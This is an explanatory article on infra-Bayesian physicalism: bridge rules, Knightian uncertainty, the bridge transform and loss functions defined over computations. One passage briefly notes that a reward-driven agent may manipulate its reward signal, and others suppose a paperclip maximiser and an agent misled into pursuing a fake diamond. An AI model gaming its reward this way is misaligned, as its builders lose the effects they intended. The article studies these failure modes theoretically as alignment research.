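# Loss functions over computational facts in infra-Bayesian physicalism

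## Agents that reason about a world containing themselves

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is a mathematical theory of how an ideal agent could form beliefs and make choices while treating itself as part of the physical universe. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), published it with Alexander Appel in 2021, and Marcus Ogren set out a revision in 2025. In this literature, an agent is anything that receives observations, takes actions and prefers some outcomes to others. Theorists often express these preferences as a loss function, which assigns each outcome a number that the agent tries to keep small.

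Infra-Bayesian physicalism is distinctive in what it counts as an outcome. Its loss depends on which computations the universe runs and on what those computations output. In reinforcement learning, the usual framework for agents that learn by trial and error, the agent instead receives a reward signal together with its observations. A loss over computations only makes sense given a definition of "the universe runs this computation", and most of the theory's machinery exists to supply one.

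### The agent outside its world

The textbook ideal agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step, AIXI sends an action to its environment, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. AIXI does not know which environment it faces, so it considers every computable one. Each candidate is a program that takes in actions and outputs observations and rewards. A program ℓ bits long starts with weight 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs get more weight. AIXI drops the candidates that its observations contradict and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward under those that remain.

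This picture contains no machine running AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare such an agent to Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei sees the screen and presses the buttons, and nothing in the game can reach into his head. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use the same comparison and call AIXI, which Hutter invented, a "Cartesian dualist". Theorists model a Cartesian agent as separate from its environment, with only actions and observations passing between the two. On the AI-risk podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy described the classical agent as two channels, input and output, with no physical world in the model.

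Unlike Alexei, a robot in a laboratory has its processor in the same room as the things it handles, and someone can unplug it or rewrite its memory. Demski and Garrabrant call an agent in this position Emmy, and she faces problems that Alexei does not. Her choice of action is itself a fact about her environment, so it is unclear what it means for her to compare that action with the alternatives. She is also smaller than the world that contains her, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it.

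Emmy's size is a problem for the mathematics because the standard guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, a condition called realizability. Even AIXI, which has an enormous set of hypotheses, can fail to meet this condition. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI is optimal for environments whose probabilities some program can approximate from below, but AIXI itself falls outside that class. If the world contains a second AIXI, the true environment is no longer among the first one's hypotheses.

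Researchers use the term naturalized induction for the task of repairing this. *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of a paper by Nate Soares, describes the task as using sensory data to infer a universe that "embeds (and computes) the agent". Some approaches stay close to AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter view one favorably, which gives the candidate environments access to a special oracle so that the agent and its environments are at the same level of computability. They put infra-Bayesian physicalism among the "more extreme departures" and do not analyse it. That description is fair, because Kosoy and Appel drop the division between agent and environment and start from the physicalist agent, which models the whole universe, including itself, without giving its own viewpoint special status.

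### What a bridge rule costs

A Cartesian agent's hypotheses have to predict its observations, and the laws of physics alone do not do that. Quantum field theory, for example, describes fields and has no term for the pixel values a camera will record when it turns two degrees to the right. The agent also needs a bridge rule, which translates between a physical description of the world and the agent's observations, actions or values.

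*Building Phenomenological Bridges*, an early essay on the problem, gives a toy example in which an agent called Cai sees a sequence of colours (cyan, magenta and yellow) and supposes that it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid whose tiles are black, white or grey. On one hypothesis, the bridge is simple, with black neighbours looking cyan, white ones yellow and grey ones magenta, but the laws by which tiles change are complicated and have exceptions. On a rival hypothesis, grey tiles to the north look cyan, as black ones do, and this exception in the bridge reduces the laws to a single line. Both hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen, but they lead to different predictions about what it will see next. A more complex bridge can therefore allow simpler physics, and vice versa. If there were no limit on the bridge's complexity, an agent could maintain that the universe is a single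 apricot, with each atom tied separately to some elaborate experience.

A realistic agent needs a long bridge rule, and under a prior like AIXI's each bit of length halves a hypothesis's starting weight. A 1,000-bit bridge rule therefore reduces that weight by a factor of 2^1000. This penalty is arguably less serious than it sounds for an ideal learner of this kind. Such a learner makes up the deficit after roughly a thousand bits' worth of bad predictions, and a camera delivers a thousand bits very quickly. The argument is weaker for practical learners. For example, a game that rewards the player only for typing the right n-bit password takes on the order of 2^n attempts to learn, although the password adds only n bits to the game's description.

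Kosoy's main complaint about bridge rules, in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, is the kind of reasoning they produce. Suppose someone throws a towel over an AI's camera, and every pixel goes black. One hypothesis is that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, at which point the fine-structure constant changes. A physicist would call this crazy, but a Cartesian agent has to take it fairly seriously, because "all pixels black" is a very short description in the language of its observations, and the extra clause adds only a few bits. In the language of physics, the same event is a very complicated arrangement of matter in and around one particular camera, so a law that singled it out would be long.

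Two further problems come from the same source. A Cartesian agent takes its own existence as given, so it cannot count the fact that a theory such as evolution explains its existence as evidence for that theory. Its long bridge rules also make it vulnerable to a simulation argument. A powerful being in some hypothetical universe could simulate the agent's surroundings and give the simulation a much shorter bridge rule than reality has. The agent would then become confident that it lives in the simulation, and would act on whatever the simulator chose to show it.

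The physicalist agent's hypotheses describe the universe from a bird's-eye view. In Kosoy's proposal, the agent knows its own source code, searches the described universe for places where that code is running, and expects to observe the inputs the code receives there. A single fixed operation, the bridge transform, translates every hypothesis into predictions about the agent's observations, so no hypothesis needs the added complexity of specifying its own bridge.

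### Uncertainty without probabilities

The "infra-Bayesian" half of the name refers to a way of handling worlds that the agent cannot fully model. Kosoy's example on AXRP is an agent that sees one bit a day. The bits on even days follow a pattern that the agent could learn, while those on odd days fit none of its hypotheses. A Bayesian agent may fail to learn the even-day pattern, because the misfit on odd days can keep it from settling on the right one. Treating the odd bits as noise by spreading probability evenly over them does not help if they are not uniform.

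Infra-Bayesianism lets the agent have Knightian uncertainty about part of the world, meaning that it assigns no probabilities to that part and guards against the worst case. The agent holds a set of probability distributions instead of a single one.

For example, suppose an agent knows only that the chance of rain tomorrow is between 0.1 and 0.5. Leaving the umbrella at home brings a loss of 10 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, while carrying it brings a loss of 4 either way. A Bayesian who settles on the midpoint, 0.3, computes an expected loss of 3 for leaving the umbrella, and so leaves it. The infra-Bayesian agent judges each option by its highest expected loss over the range. For leaving the umbrella, this is 5, at a 0.5 chance of rain, which is worse than 4, so the agent carries it. This rule is attractive because it guarantees that the expected loss will be no worse than the agent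 computed, wherever in the range the true chance lies.

Kosoy and Appel use contributions, which are like probability distributions except that their total may be less than one. For example, a contribution could assign 0.5 to rain and 0.3 to dry weather, leaving 0.2 unassigned. An ultracontribution is a set of contributions that is convex, closed, and downward-closed. Convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member, closed means that the set includes its boundary, and downward-closed means that if a contribution belongs to the set, so does every contribution that gives no outcome more probability. The expected loss under an ultracontribution is the highest expected loss of any member. If losses are never negative, including the smaller contributions does not change this maximum.

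The missing weight is useful when the agent considers a hypothetical. To consider only the case of rain, the agent keeps the members of its set that put zero weight on dry weather. These include the contribution (0.5, 0), because it lies below (0.5, 0.5). A Bayesian would rescale the 0.5 to 1, but the infra-Bayesian agent leaves it unchanged, so the missing 0.5 still shows how much weight the excluded case carried. Total uncertainty is the set of all contributions, under which the expected loss of an act is its loss in the worst possible outcome.

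### Computations and physics side by side

An agent with limited time has not run every program it might care about, and it does not know what most of them output. The theory therefore treats mathematics as something one can be uncertain about. Given a finite set of programs and a finite alphabet of possible outputs, a computational universe, written y, assigns an output to every program in the set. Γ is the collection of all such assignments. For a program that multiplies 7 by 9, some members of Γ assign the correct output, 63, and others assign 42 or 16. Most members of Γ are wrong about at least one program. With three programs that each return a single bit, for example, Γ has eight members, and at most one of them is right about all three programs.

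Some programs never halt, so they have no correct output. Kosoy says on AXRP that this does no harm. Each y still assigns such a program an output, but the agent never gets evidence about that output and stays uncertain about it forever.

The physical state space is a separate set, Φ. Each member of Φ is best thought of as a complete history of a universe, such as all the frames in one run of a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change by fixed rules). Different hypotheses may use different Φ, since one may be about particles and another about fields.

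A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about computation and physics. It consists of a Φ and an ultracontribution Θ over pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x is a physical state. Θ must include at least one contribution with total mass one. Suppose the physical universe contains a working calculator on which someone has typed 7 × 9. Because its belief is joint, the agent can be certain that the product and the number on the screen agree without knowing either. Kosoy calls this entanglement between computation and physics, and the theory uses it to work out which computations the universe is running.

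The answer is a set α of computational universes that are compatible with the physical world. Members of α can differ only about facts that nothing physical depends on. If 7 × 9 = 63 in every member of α, then physics fixes the product, and the universe counts as running the multiplication program, which is then called realised. If the product is 63 in one member and 42 in another, then nothing physical depends on it. Nobody has worked it out on a calculator or in their head, or laid out 63 tiles in seven rows of nine. The facts that physics fixes are called manifest facts, and a smaller α means that physics fixes more of them.

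The set α can express more than a list of which programs are running. If it contains exactly those y in which the product is odd, physics fixes the product's parity and nothing else. It could also contain exactly those y in which two programs give the same output, so that physics fixes that the outputs match but fixes neither output. The true y must always be a member of α, and the agent's loss function takes such pairs (y, α) as input.

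### The bridge transform

The bridge transform turns a belief about y and x into a belief about y, α and x. On AXRP, Kosoy explains the idea by comparing two counterfactuals: the physical world that follows if the program outputs 0, and the one that follows if it outputs 1. If the two worlds are the same, there is no evidence that the universe runs the program. If they have nothing in common, the universe certainly runs it. If they partly overlap, the amount of overlap determines the probability that the universe runs it.

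The formal version goes as follows. Given a hypothesis Θ, the transform Br(Θ) is the set of all contributions θ over triples (y, α, x) that satisfy two conditions:

- **Support.** θ puts weight only on triples in which y belongs to α.
- **Swapping.** Take any function s from Γ to Γ. In every triple replace y by s(y), leaving α and x as they are. Delete the weight on triples where s(y) is not in α, and then ignore α. What is left, a contribution over pairs (y, x), belongs to Θ.

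The swapping condition requires that if physics determines only that the true y is in α, then replacing y with another member of α, while keeping the physical world fixed, must give a situation that the hypothesis already allowed.

The test can be applied to the calculator, with one program whose output is either 63 or 42. The agent is totally uncertain which, but sure that the screen shows the output. If the screen shows 63, α cannot contain both answers. If it did, swapping the output from 63 to 42 would keep the weight, because 42 is in α, and move it to "the output is 42 and the screen shows 63", which the hypothesis forbids. So α must be {63}, and the program is realised. If the calculator is unplugged, the screen is blank whatever the output is. The same swap then leads to "the output is 42 and the screen is blank", which the hypothesis allows, so an α containing both answers passes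 the test.

When the screen is blank, α = {63} also passes. Replacing 63 with 42 gives a value outside α, so the condition deletes the weight, leaving the empty contribution, which belongs to every ultracontribution. The 2021 transform, which Ogren calls liberal to distinguish it from a conservative 2025 version, therefore never rules out that more facts are manifest than the hypothesis requires. This puts a strange constraint on the agent's goals.

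The definition is compact, but it was not derived from anything more basic and is justified mainly by its properties. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies the transform to quantum measurement, calls the framework "still somewhat tentative". It objects in particular to the use of every function s from Γ to itself, which looks unnatural when the members of Γ are assignments of outputs to programs.

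### One program and one lamp

The intermediate cases require a numerical example. Suppose there is a single program that outputs 0 or 1, and the physical world consists of a lamp that is either green or red. The agent is totally uncertain about the output but has definite probabilities for the lamp's color given the output.

| | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Program outputs 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Program outputs 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
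| Overlap (the smaller entry) | 0.3 | 0.1 |

A standard measure of how much the lamp depends on the program is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two rows. Here it is ½(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6, and the rows overlap by the remaining 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

The program is unrealised when α = {0, 1}, that is, when physics is compatible with both outputs. The transform can place a total weight of at most 0.4 there, which follows from bounding the green-lamp and red-lamp parts separately. Because both outputs are in α, the swap that sends every output to 1 preserves all the green-lamp weight and moves it to "output 1, green", where the hypothesis allows at most 0.3. Similarly, the swap that sends every output to 0 moves all the red-lamp weight to "output 0, red", where the limit is 0.1.

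The probability that the program is unrealised can also reach 0.4. One contribution that achieves this has output 0 throughout. It puts 0.3 on green and 0.1 on red with α = {0, 1}, and the remaining 0.6 on green with α = {0}. Without any swap, this reproduces the first row of the table. Swapping in output 1 removes the 0.6, and the rest fits under the second row. So the upper probability that the program is unrealised, meaning the highest probability that any contribution in the transform gives it, is exactly 0.4. This is an instance of Proposition 2.6, whose proof in *infra bayesian physicalism proofs part i* uses the same argument for any two distributions to show that the upper probability is always one minus their total variation distance.

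The 0.4 is easier to understand if we treat the lamp as a mixture of two mechanisms. With probability 0.4, its colour doesn't depend on the program and is green three times in four. With probability 0.6, it matches the output perfectly, green for 0 and red for 1. Green then has probability 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 when the output is 0, and 0.3 when it is 1, as in the table. Any mixture of this type that fits the table must give the second mechanism a probability of at least 0.6, so 0.4 is the upper probability that the program is unrealised. The upper probability that it is realised is 1. The two sum to 1.4, which is possible because upper probabilities can sum to more than 1. The quantum paper works with the upper probability that something is unrealised because it is the informative one.

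### Why ordinary probability will not do

The bridge transform can be applied to a single probability distribution over outputs and lamps, since the contributions lying below a given distribution form an ultracontribution. Using one would be simpler, but the result is useless because more or less every program counts as running all the time.

The unplugged calculator's screen is blank whether the product is 63 or 42. Under total uncertainty about the product, the upper probability that the multiplication is unrealised is 1, as it should be. The result is different for a Bayesian agent that gives each answer probability 0.5. Putting all the weight on α = {63, 42} fails, because the swap that sends everything to 42 puts a weight of 1 on "the output is 42 and the screen is blank", where the hypothesis allows only 0.5. A contribution that keeps its full total of one can pass only if α contains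 a single member, the true y, and then every program is realised. Contributions with weight missing do a little better, which accounts for the "more or less", and here they raise the upper probability of "unrealised" to 0.5. That upper probability is 0.01 for an agent 99 per cent sure of 63, and zero for an agent that is certain. The certain agent would have to conclude that its universe computes 7 × 9, even though the screen is blank.

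The definite odds cause the error. To test whether physics depends on a program, the agent has to be able to suppose any output without penalty, but a probability distribution gives less weight to less likely outputs. Under Knightian uncertainty every output has full weight, so only a physical difference can block a swap. The Bayesian verdict could be defended for 7 × 9, because an agent that knows the product is itself a part of the universe that depends on it. That defense doesn't cover every program in Γ, since a Bayesian agent also has odds on programs that nothing in the universe has ever run.

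## Why the goals are not defined over physical states

The bridge transform gives the agent beliefs about both computations and physics. Kosoy and Appel reject a loss function that assigns a number to each member of Φ, the physical state space, because Φ changes from one hypothesis to the next. Such a loss function would be the obvious choice because people usually describe their goals in terms of physics alone. A manufacturer wants more paperclips and a doctor wants fewer cases of malaria, and these quantities seem to be facts about how matter is arranged.

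### When the world model changes

The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose its programmers give it a world model made of everyday objects and a function that counts the objects labelled "paperclip". The agent then learns quantum field theory, which predicts the behaviour of steel better and so helps it make more paperclips. But a state of a quantum field doesn't include a list of objects, so the counting function no longer has anything to count.

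This is an ontological crisis, a term from de Blanc (2011), *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent's ontology is the set of states and things in its model of the world. In de Blanc's example, an agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms, but the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic and may not appear at all.

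An agent can avoid the crisis by pursuing only a reward that arrives with its observations, as AIXI does, because the observations keep the same form whatever the agent learns about physics. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal.

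The cryptographer Wei Dai has argued that people face ontological crises too. Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its utility function (a loss function with the sign reversed, so that higher is better) takes a list of objects with shapes and colours as input. When a prankster replaces the robot's world model with modern particle physics, the function no longer gets such a list, and the robot crashes. Human values also seem to need particular kinds of input. Our everyday models treat the self, other people and inert matter as basic categories, and pain as something like a label attached to a person, but particle physics has no such labels.

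According to Dai, people avoid crashing because they never switch fully to a physical model of the world. They keep the everyday model and consult physics for particular predictions, so an engineer can use quantum mechanics to design a laser without deciding which movements of particles count as pain. Dai doubts that this will still work in a future where people can be copied or merged. Human world models evolved piecemeal, so there may be no principled way to translate the values that depend on them, and Dai thinks the problem may have no solution.

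### Translating the old goal

De Blanc proposes keeping the old utility function and translating each state of the new model back into the old one. The proposal applies to models with finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent acts, and the model moves to another state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The state it reaches determines the probabilities of what the agent observes. A map φ sends each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a state in the new model is the average of the old utilities under that distribution.

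The map has to come from the structure of the two models, since the names of the states carry no information. De Blanc looks for φ and a second map in the opposite direction that let each model simulate the other. To simulate the new model, one translates its state into the old model, uses the old model to predict what an action will do, and translates the prediction back. The result should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about observations. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and chooses the two maps that minimise the total.

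The paper tests this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions. It can step left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers the corridor has five positions. De Blanc's program searched for the maps by making small improvements from random starting points, and it got stuck at several different solutions. The best of ten runs matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and split the new middle position about evenly between the two old middle positions.

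| Position in the new corridor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old position under φ | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if only the right end counts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the old positions were worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as intuition suggests. When the same map is applied to a goal that varies along the corridor (last row), the first and last steps become worth twice as much as the two in the middle. An agent that cared about how far along it was would presumably want equal steps (1, 1.75, 2.5, 3.25, 4), but the method doesn't favour them because it chooses φ without using the utility function.

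This causes a worse problem for goals about things the agent cannot observe. Suppose an agent wants a real diamond, and its old model has one state in which a box holds a diamond and another in which it holds a perfect fake. If the two states look the same and respond the same way to every action, a map that swaps them scores as well as one that doesn't. After the translation, the agent may work to obtain the fake. Goals of this kind were the reason for giving up reward signals.

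De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it requires too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors never change, and it doesn't cover continuous models, which include most of physics.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, approaches the problem through ethics. In *Rescuing the utility function*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, he imagines a species that values warmth for its own sake and then discovers that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair that the universe contains no real warmth. Yudkowsky thinks they should go on valuing warmth, which turns out to be made of moving particles. By default, if X turns out to consist of Y, we should feel about Y as we felt about X.

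Yudkowsky offers this as a norm and concedes that consistency alone does not require it. An agent that stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent as one that transferred its concern to particles. He addresses the argument to people who are still undecided, and appeals to their sense that ending up valuing nothing would be silly.

The norm is appealing, but it doesn't provide a procedure. Arbital discusses people who have lumped the heat of chilli peppers together with the heat of a fire, so it isn't obvious which physical things should inherit the value they place on heat. In another case, people have adopted the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric and decided that they value the fluid. They would do better to go back to their original feelings about warmth than to look for whatever most resembles caloric. A person can make these judgements one at a time, but an agent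 with a prior over thousands of physical theories needs a rule that covers all of them in advance.

### The cost of a map in every hypothesis

A physicalist agent always faces the problem de Blanc described, because its hypotheses use many ontologies at once. To choose an action, the agent must average its loss over all of them, but a loss function written for particle states is undefined on field states.

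Kosoy and Appel consider an obvious repair, which is to choose one set of states, Φ₀, in which the agent's values are easy to express, such as a set of possible arrangements of everyday objects. Every hypothesis would then have to include a map ν from its own Φ to Φ₀. The loss of a physical state x would be the loss of ν(x), so the agent could compare hypotheses about particles with hypotheses about fields.

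ν is a problem because it is a bridge rule. It translates from physics to the agent's values instead of its observations, but the consequences are much the same. A hypothesis that includes ν already fully specifies how to find paperclips among quantum fields, so any further clause can refer to paperclips while adding little complexity. Kosoy and Appel's example is the clause "if all the paperclips are red, the fine-structure constant doubles".

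Suppose the recipe for finding paperclips takes 10,000 bits and the extra clause takes 20. If every hypothesis must include the recipe, the strange hypothesis is only 20 bits longer than the ordinary one and starts with about a millionth of its weight. If hypotheses consist of physics alone, only the strange one needs the recipe, so it is 10,020 bits longer and its relative weight falls to 2^−10,020. The two hypotheses make the same predictions until all the paperclips are red, so no evidence will separate them before then.

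This may be worse than the case of the towel over the camera, because the events that are easiest to describe in Φ₀ are the ones the agent is trying to bring about or prevent, whereas a covered camera is an accident. A paperclip maximiser would have to take seriously many hypotheses in which physics changes once there are a trillion paperclips, and it could not test them without making that many.

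The simulation argument also returns in a new form. The powerful being arranges the microscopic matter of its own hypothetical universe to encode, in a plain format, a description in terms of Φ₀ of how many paperclips the agent's world contains and where they are. For this universe ν is very short because it only has to read off the description, whereas for the real universe it has to pick out paperclips from quantum fields. The hypothetical universe therefore gets far more prior weight, and the being can make the recorded number of paperclips depend on whether the agent does what the being wants.

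The argument is strong against a ν that each hypothesis supplies for itself. It is weaker against de Blanc's φ, which a fixed procedure computes from the structure of the two models, so no hypothesis has its own map to shorten. The bridge transform is also a fixed procedure that applies to every hypothesis. The main difference is that de Blanc's procedure compares states by how they respond to the agent's actions and what its sensors detect, so it still depends on the boundary between agent and environment, while the bridge transform's test applies to any program, whether or not the agent can observe the result.

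### One domain for every hypothesis

Kosoy and Appel define the loss over facts about computations, on the philosophical view that value belongs to the computations that physical processes carry out. Hypotheses can differ in Φ, but they all share the same Γ. The agent applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis separately, discards the physical state, and keeps the pairs (y, α). It then mixes the hypotheses according to their prior weights. It could not mix them earlier because different ontologies have no physical states in common.

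For example, suppose an agent wants the universe to run a certain program, with a loss of 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. The agent gives a weight of 0.7 to a theory of particles, under which the program certainly runs. It gives the other 0.3 to a theory of fields, under which nothing physical depends on the program. The highest expected loss is 0 under the first theory and 1 under the second, so the total is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. The agent never has to specify which configuration of fields corresponds to which arrangement of particles.

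Kosoy and Appel also prove two results about what happens when the agent moves to a more detailed ontology. Suppose its coarse model of a calculator describes only the digits on the screen, and a finer model describes every transistor. Under the 2021 bridge transform, the finer model can make more facts manifest, such as the intermediate steps of the multiplication, but never fewer. If the added detail depends on the programs only through the coarse state, as the light the screen casts on the desk does, then the agent's beliefs about y and α don't change, so its expected loss doesn't change either.

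The domain is also more stable than any physical ontology. Physicists have replaced their basic entities several times, but any general-purpose programming language can express every program that another can. The definition of a paperclip also now belongs to the loss function instead of the hypotheses. A hypothesis that ties the fine-structure constant to red paperclips must therefore include the whole definition itself, and the added complexity lowers its prior probability. Kosoy and Appel claim only that such hypotheses no longer start with an overwhelming advantage over the true one, not that hostile simulations become impossible.

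### Hidden rewards as an alternative

Defining goals over something other than physical states doesn't require physicalism. Kosoy's research plan, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), lists "value ontology" as a separate problem from the privileged position that a Cartesian agent gives itself, and includes a way to approach value ontology within the Cartesian framework.

The plan rejects a simpler approach, in which an agent that cares about something it can't observe, such as the number of people with malaria, scores each sequence of observations by the expected number of cases given those observations. If its clinic reports are equally compatible with 100 cases and with 300, the agent scores both situations as 200, and a proof that it learns to do well by this score guarantees nothing about the world with 300 cases. The mathematical assumptions that make learning feasible may also be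 natural for case numbers but not for sequences of clinic reports. Finally, two agents with different sensors have scores defined over different things, so it is unclear what it would mean for them to want the same outcome.

The alternative is a theory of hidden rewards. The programmer writes a partial model of the world and defines the reward over its states. The model specifies what the agent observes in each state and, for each state and action, a set of permitted probability distributions over the next state. In the malaria case, the states could be numbers of cases, with limits on how quickly the numbers can change. A full hypothesis adds its own, more detailed states (mosquitoes, rainfall, hospitals), exact probabilities, and a map from each detailed state to a state of the programmer's model. When translated by this map, the hypothesis's behaviour must stay within what the partial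 model permits.

This framework is close to ordinary reinforcement learning, and concepts such as regret (the amount an agent loses by not knowing the truth from the start) carry over directly. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a special case in which an agent can compute the best policy efficiently. Kosoy and Appel had no comparable learning results for physicalist agents when they published the theory.

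Learning theorists usually have to rule out traps, which are mistakes an agent cannot undo, but that isn't enough when rewards are hidden. If two treatments affect malaria differently and the difference never appears in any report, the agent can try both forever without learning which is better. The programmer's partial model also restricts what the agent can expect to see, and there is no reason to expect the real world to fit a model chosen because it was convenient for stating a goal. Kosoy therefore looks for "undogmatic" ontologies, which are compatible with every possible stream of observations. Finding ones that also permit learning and don't reduce to a reward for observations is tricky, although a later note in the agenda reports a way to construct many examples.

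The translation map in this scheme is also a ν. Each hypothesis supplies its own, so under a prior that favours short descriptions, adding the clause about red paperclips again lowers a hypothesis's prior only slightly. Hidden rewards let a Cartesian agent care about things it cannot see, but they don't remove the distortions that come from bridge rules. Physicalism addresses both problems. It also gives agents with different bodies a common domain for their goals, which matters if an AI is meant to adopt a human user's loss function.

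### Who writes the paperclip program?

A sceptic will point out that none of the programs in Γ is labelled "paperclip". Someone has to write the program whose running counts as a paperclip existing, and doing so seems to need the same understanding of paperclips that ν would have required. The problem may only have moved from the agent's hypotheses into its loss function.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* distinguishes two difficulties in getting an AI to make diamonds. First, we may not know what diamonds ultimately are. We can define a carbon atom as one with six protons in its nucleus, and a proton as something made of quarks, but there may be unknown particles beneath the quarks. Second, even if we knew exactly what diamonds were, we might not know how to find them inside the model the AI has learned.

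Kosoy and Appel's proposal helps most with the second difficulty. Nobody has to inspect the agent's model and mark the parts that represent diamonds, because the bridge transform determines from the hypothesis itself whether the relevant programs are running. The first difficulty remains. To specify a diamond maximiser, the programmer must still choose a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a clear meaning. A possible history then counts as real when the universe runs that theory's simulation of it. Kosoy and Appel accept that a definition from classical physics and one from quantum mechanics might agree in our universe but differ in others, and they regard the choice between them as a matter of definition.

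Moving the problem still helps, because a programmer can write the definition once, in a theory that people understand, rather than once for each hypothesis the agent invents. The penalty for the definition's length also no longer distorts the agent's beliefs about physics.

But defining the loss over computations makes one kind of failure harder to notice. When Dai's robot receives the wrong input, it crashes, and its owner finds out. A loss function over computations always returns a number, so the agent would have no error to report. If the programmer defines diamonds by a classical simulation, and the agent's best theory implies that nothing physical depends on the exact output of that simulation, the agent will conclude that diamonds have never existed and look for ways to get the simulation run. The proposal therefore needs definitions that real diamonds satisfy even though they are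 quantum objects, and the bridge transform cannot supply them.

In the discussion that followed the 2021 publication, a reader asked how Φ was supposed to solve the problem of identifying ontologies, given that the agent discards the physical state before it evaluates its loss. Kosoy replied that the solution is to assert that pairs (y, α) are the correct ontology, and then to translate goals from other ontologies into that one using techniques the theory provides. Φ does not solve the problem but helps define the prior, because simplicity is easiest to judge in a description of physics. Kosoy also suggested that the theory might work without Φ, by starting from a simplicity prior over computational facts and keeping only the beliefs that the bridge transform leaves unchanged.

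## The claim that value belongs to computations

Kosoy and Appel call their position the computationalist stance. It holds that value belongs to the computations that physical processes realise, and that physical states and processes have no value of their own. Because the loss function does not depend on the physical state, the agent assigns the same loss to any two universes that agree in y and α. Physics still matters to the agent as a means, since the agent has to rearrange matter to change which programs run.

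The stance is distinct from computationalism about the mind, the theory that having a mind consists in running the right kind of program. That theory is about what minds are, not what is worth wanting, so someone could accept it and still care about an old painting for the canvas itself. Conversely, an AI that wants only diamonds can fit the computationalist stance without any view about minds. The two positions are connected mainly because most of what people value involves other people. If minds are not computations, a loss over computations will probably miss what matters most about people.

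Ogren's 2025 revision starts from the stronger claim that a thing's existence consists in the universe instantiating a certain computation, anywhere and in any way. A loss function doesn't require this claim, because an agent can accept that a boulder on an empty planet exists, whatever it computes, and not care about it.

### Dai's preferences over programs

Wei Dai proposed related goals twelve years before Kosoy and Appel. *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the 2009 essay that introduced what people now call updateless decision theory, describes an AI that knows its own source code S, receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output Y. Any program that calls S on X then receives Y, and the choice also affects programs containing a different subroutine that always gives the same outputs as S. Dai treats the physical universe as a program, P, that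 calls S at some point, so a preference about the universe is a preference about how P runs.

The AI may not know which program the universe is, so Dai gives it a list of programs P1, P2, … and a utility function on vectors ⟨E1, E2, …⟩, where each Ei is an execution history of Pi. For each possible output Y, the AI forms a probability distribution over these vectors. It chooses the Y with the highest expected utility.

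One of Dai's examples is counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in which an AI has $100 and someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, a being called Omega asks for the $100. On tails, Omega pays the AI $10,000 if it predicts that the AI would have paid on heads. Dai writes this as a short program that takes the result of the toss as input, and the utility is the AI's final balance, averaged over the two runs. If Omega predicts perfectly, an AI whose code pays ends with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An AI whose code refuses ends with $100 either way, so paying is the better choice. The balance is a variable in a program, so the AI's preferences don't have to refer to physical money.

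Dai left two problems open. The first is how the AI gets beliefs about the outputs of programs it has not run. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies them. The second is how to translate preferences about the physical universe faithfully into preferences about programs. Kosoy and Appel address the first problem with Knightian uncertainty over Γ. On the second, they restrict preferences much more than Dai does. Their physicalist agent has preferences about the programs that the universe runs, whereas Dai's AI has preferences about the program that the universe is. An execution history of that program, P, contains everything that happens in the universe, including how many computers run the same software and how thick their wires are. Dai's utility function may depend on any of these details, but the pair (y, α) leaves them out.

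Dai therefore doesn't need a test for whether the universe runs a given program. The essay suggests that we may have direct preferences about mathematical structures, in which case those structures need not exist physically. For Kosoy and Appel, the agent cares mostly about which programs run.

### What the claim assumes

The stance assumes that some computation determines everything that matters about a life. On AXRP, Kosoy gives the example of a program that represents a person having a nice bath and eating tasty food, and suggests that a whole society, with its people and their interactions, is also a computation. The best objection, made by philosophers such as John Searle, is that simulating a process doesn't reproduce it. Just as a simulated fire burns nothing down, a simulated brain may feel nothing.

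The formalism can accommodate part of this objection. Someone who suspects that feeling depends on the chemistry of neurons can write a loss function that depends on whether a program tracking that chemistry molecule by molecule is running. A living brain would run this program, but a chip that reproduced only the pattern of firing would not. However, no loss function on (y, α) can distinguish the molecules themselves from an equally detailed simulation of them. Anyone who thinks the molecules themselves are necessary has to reject the claim that value belongs to computations, and the mathematics gives them no reason to reconsider.

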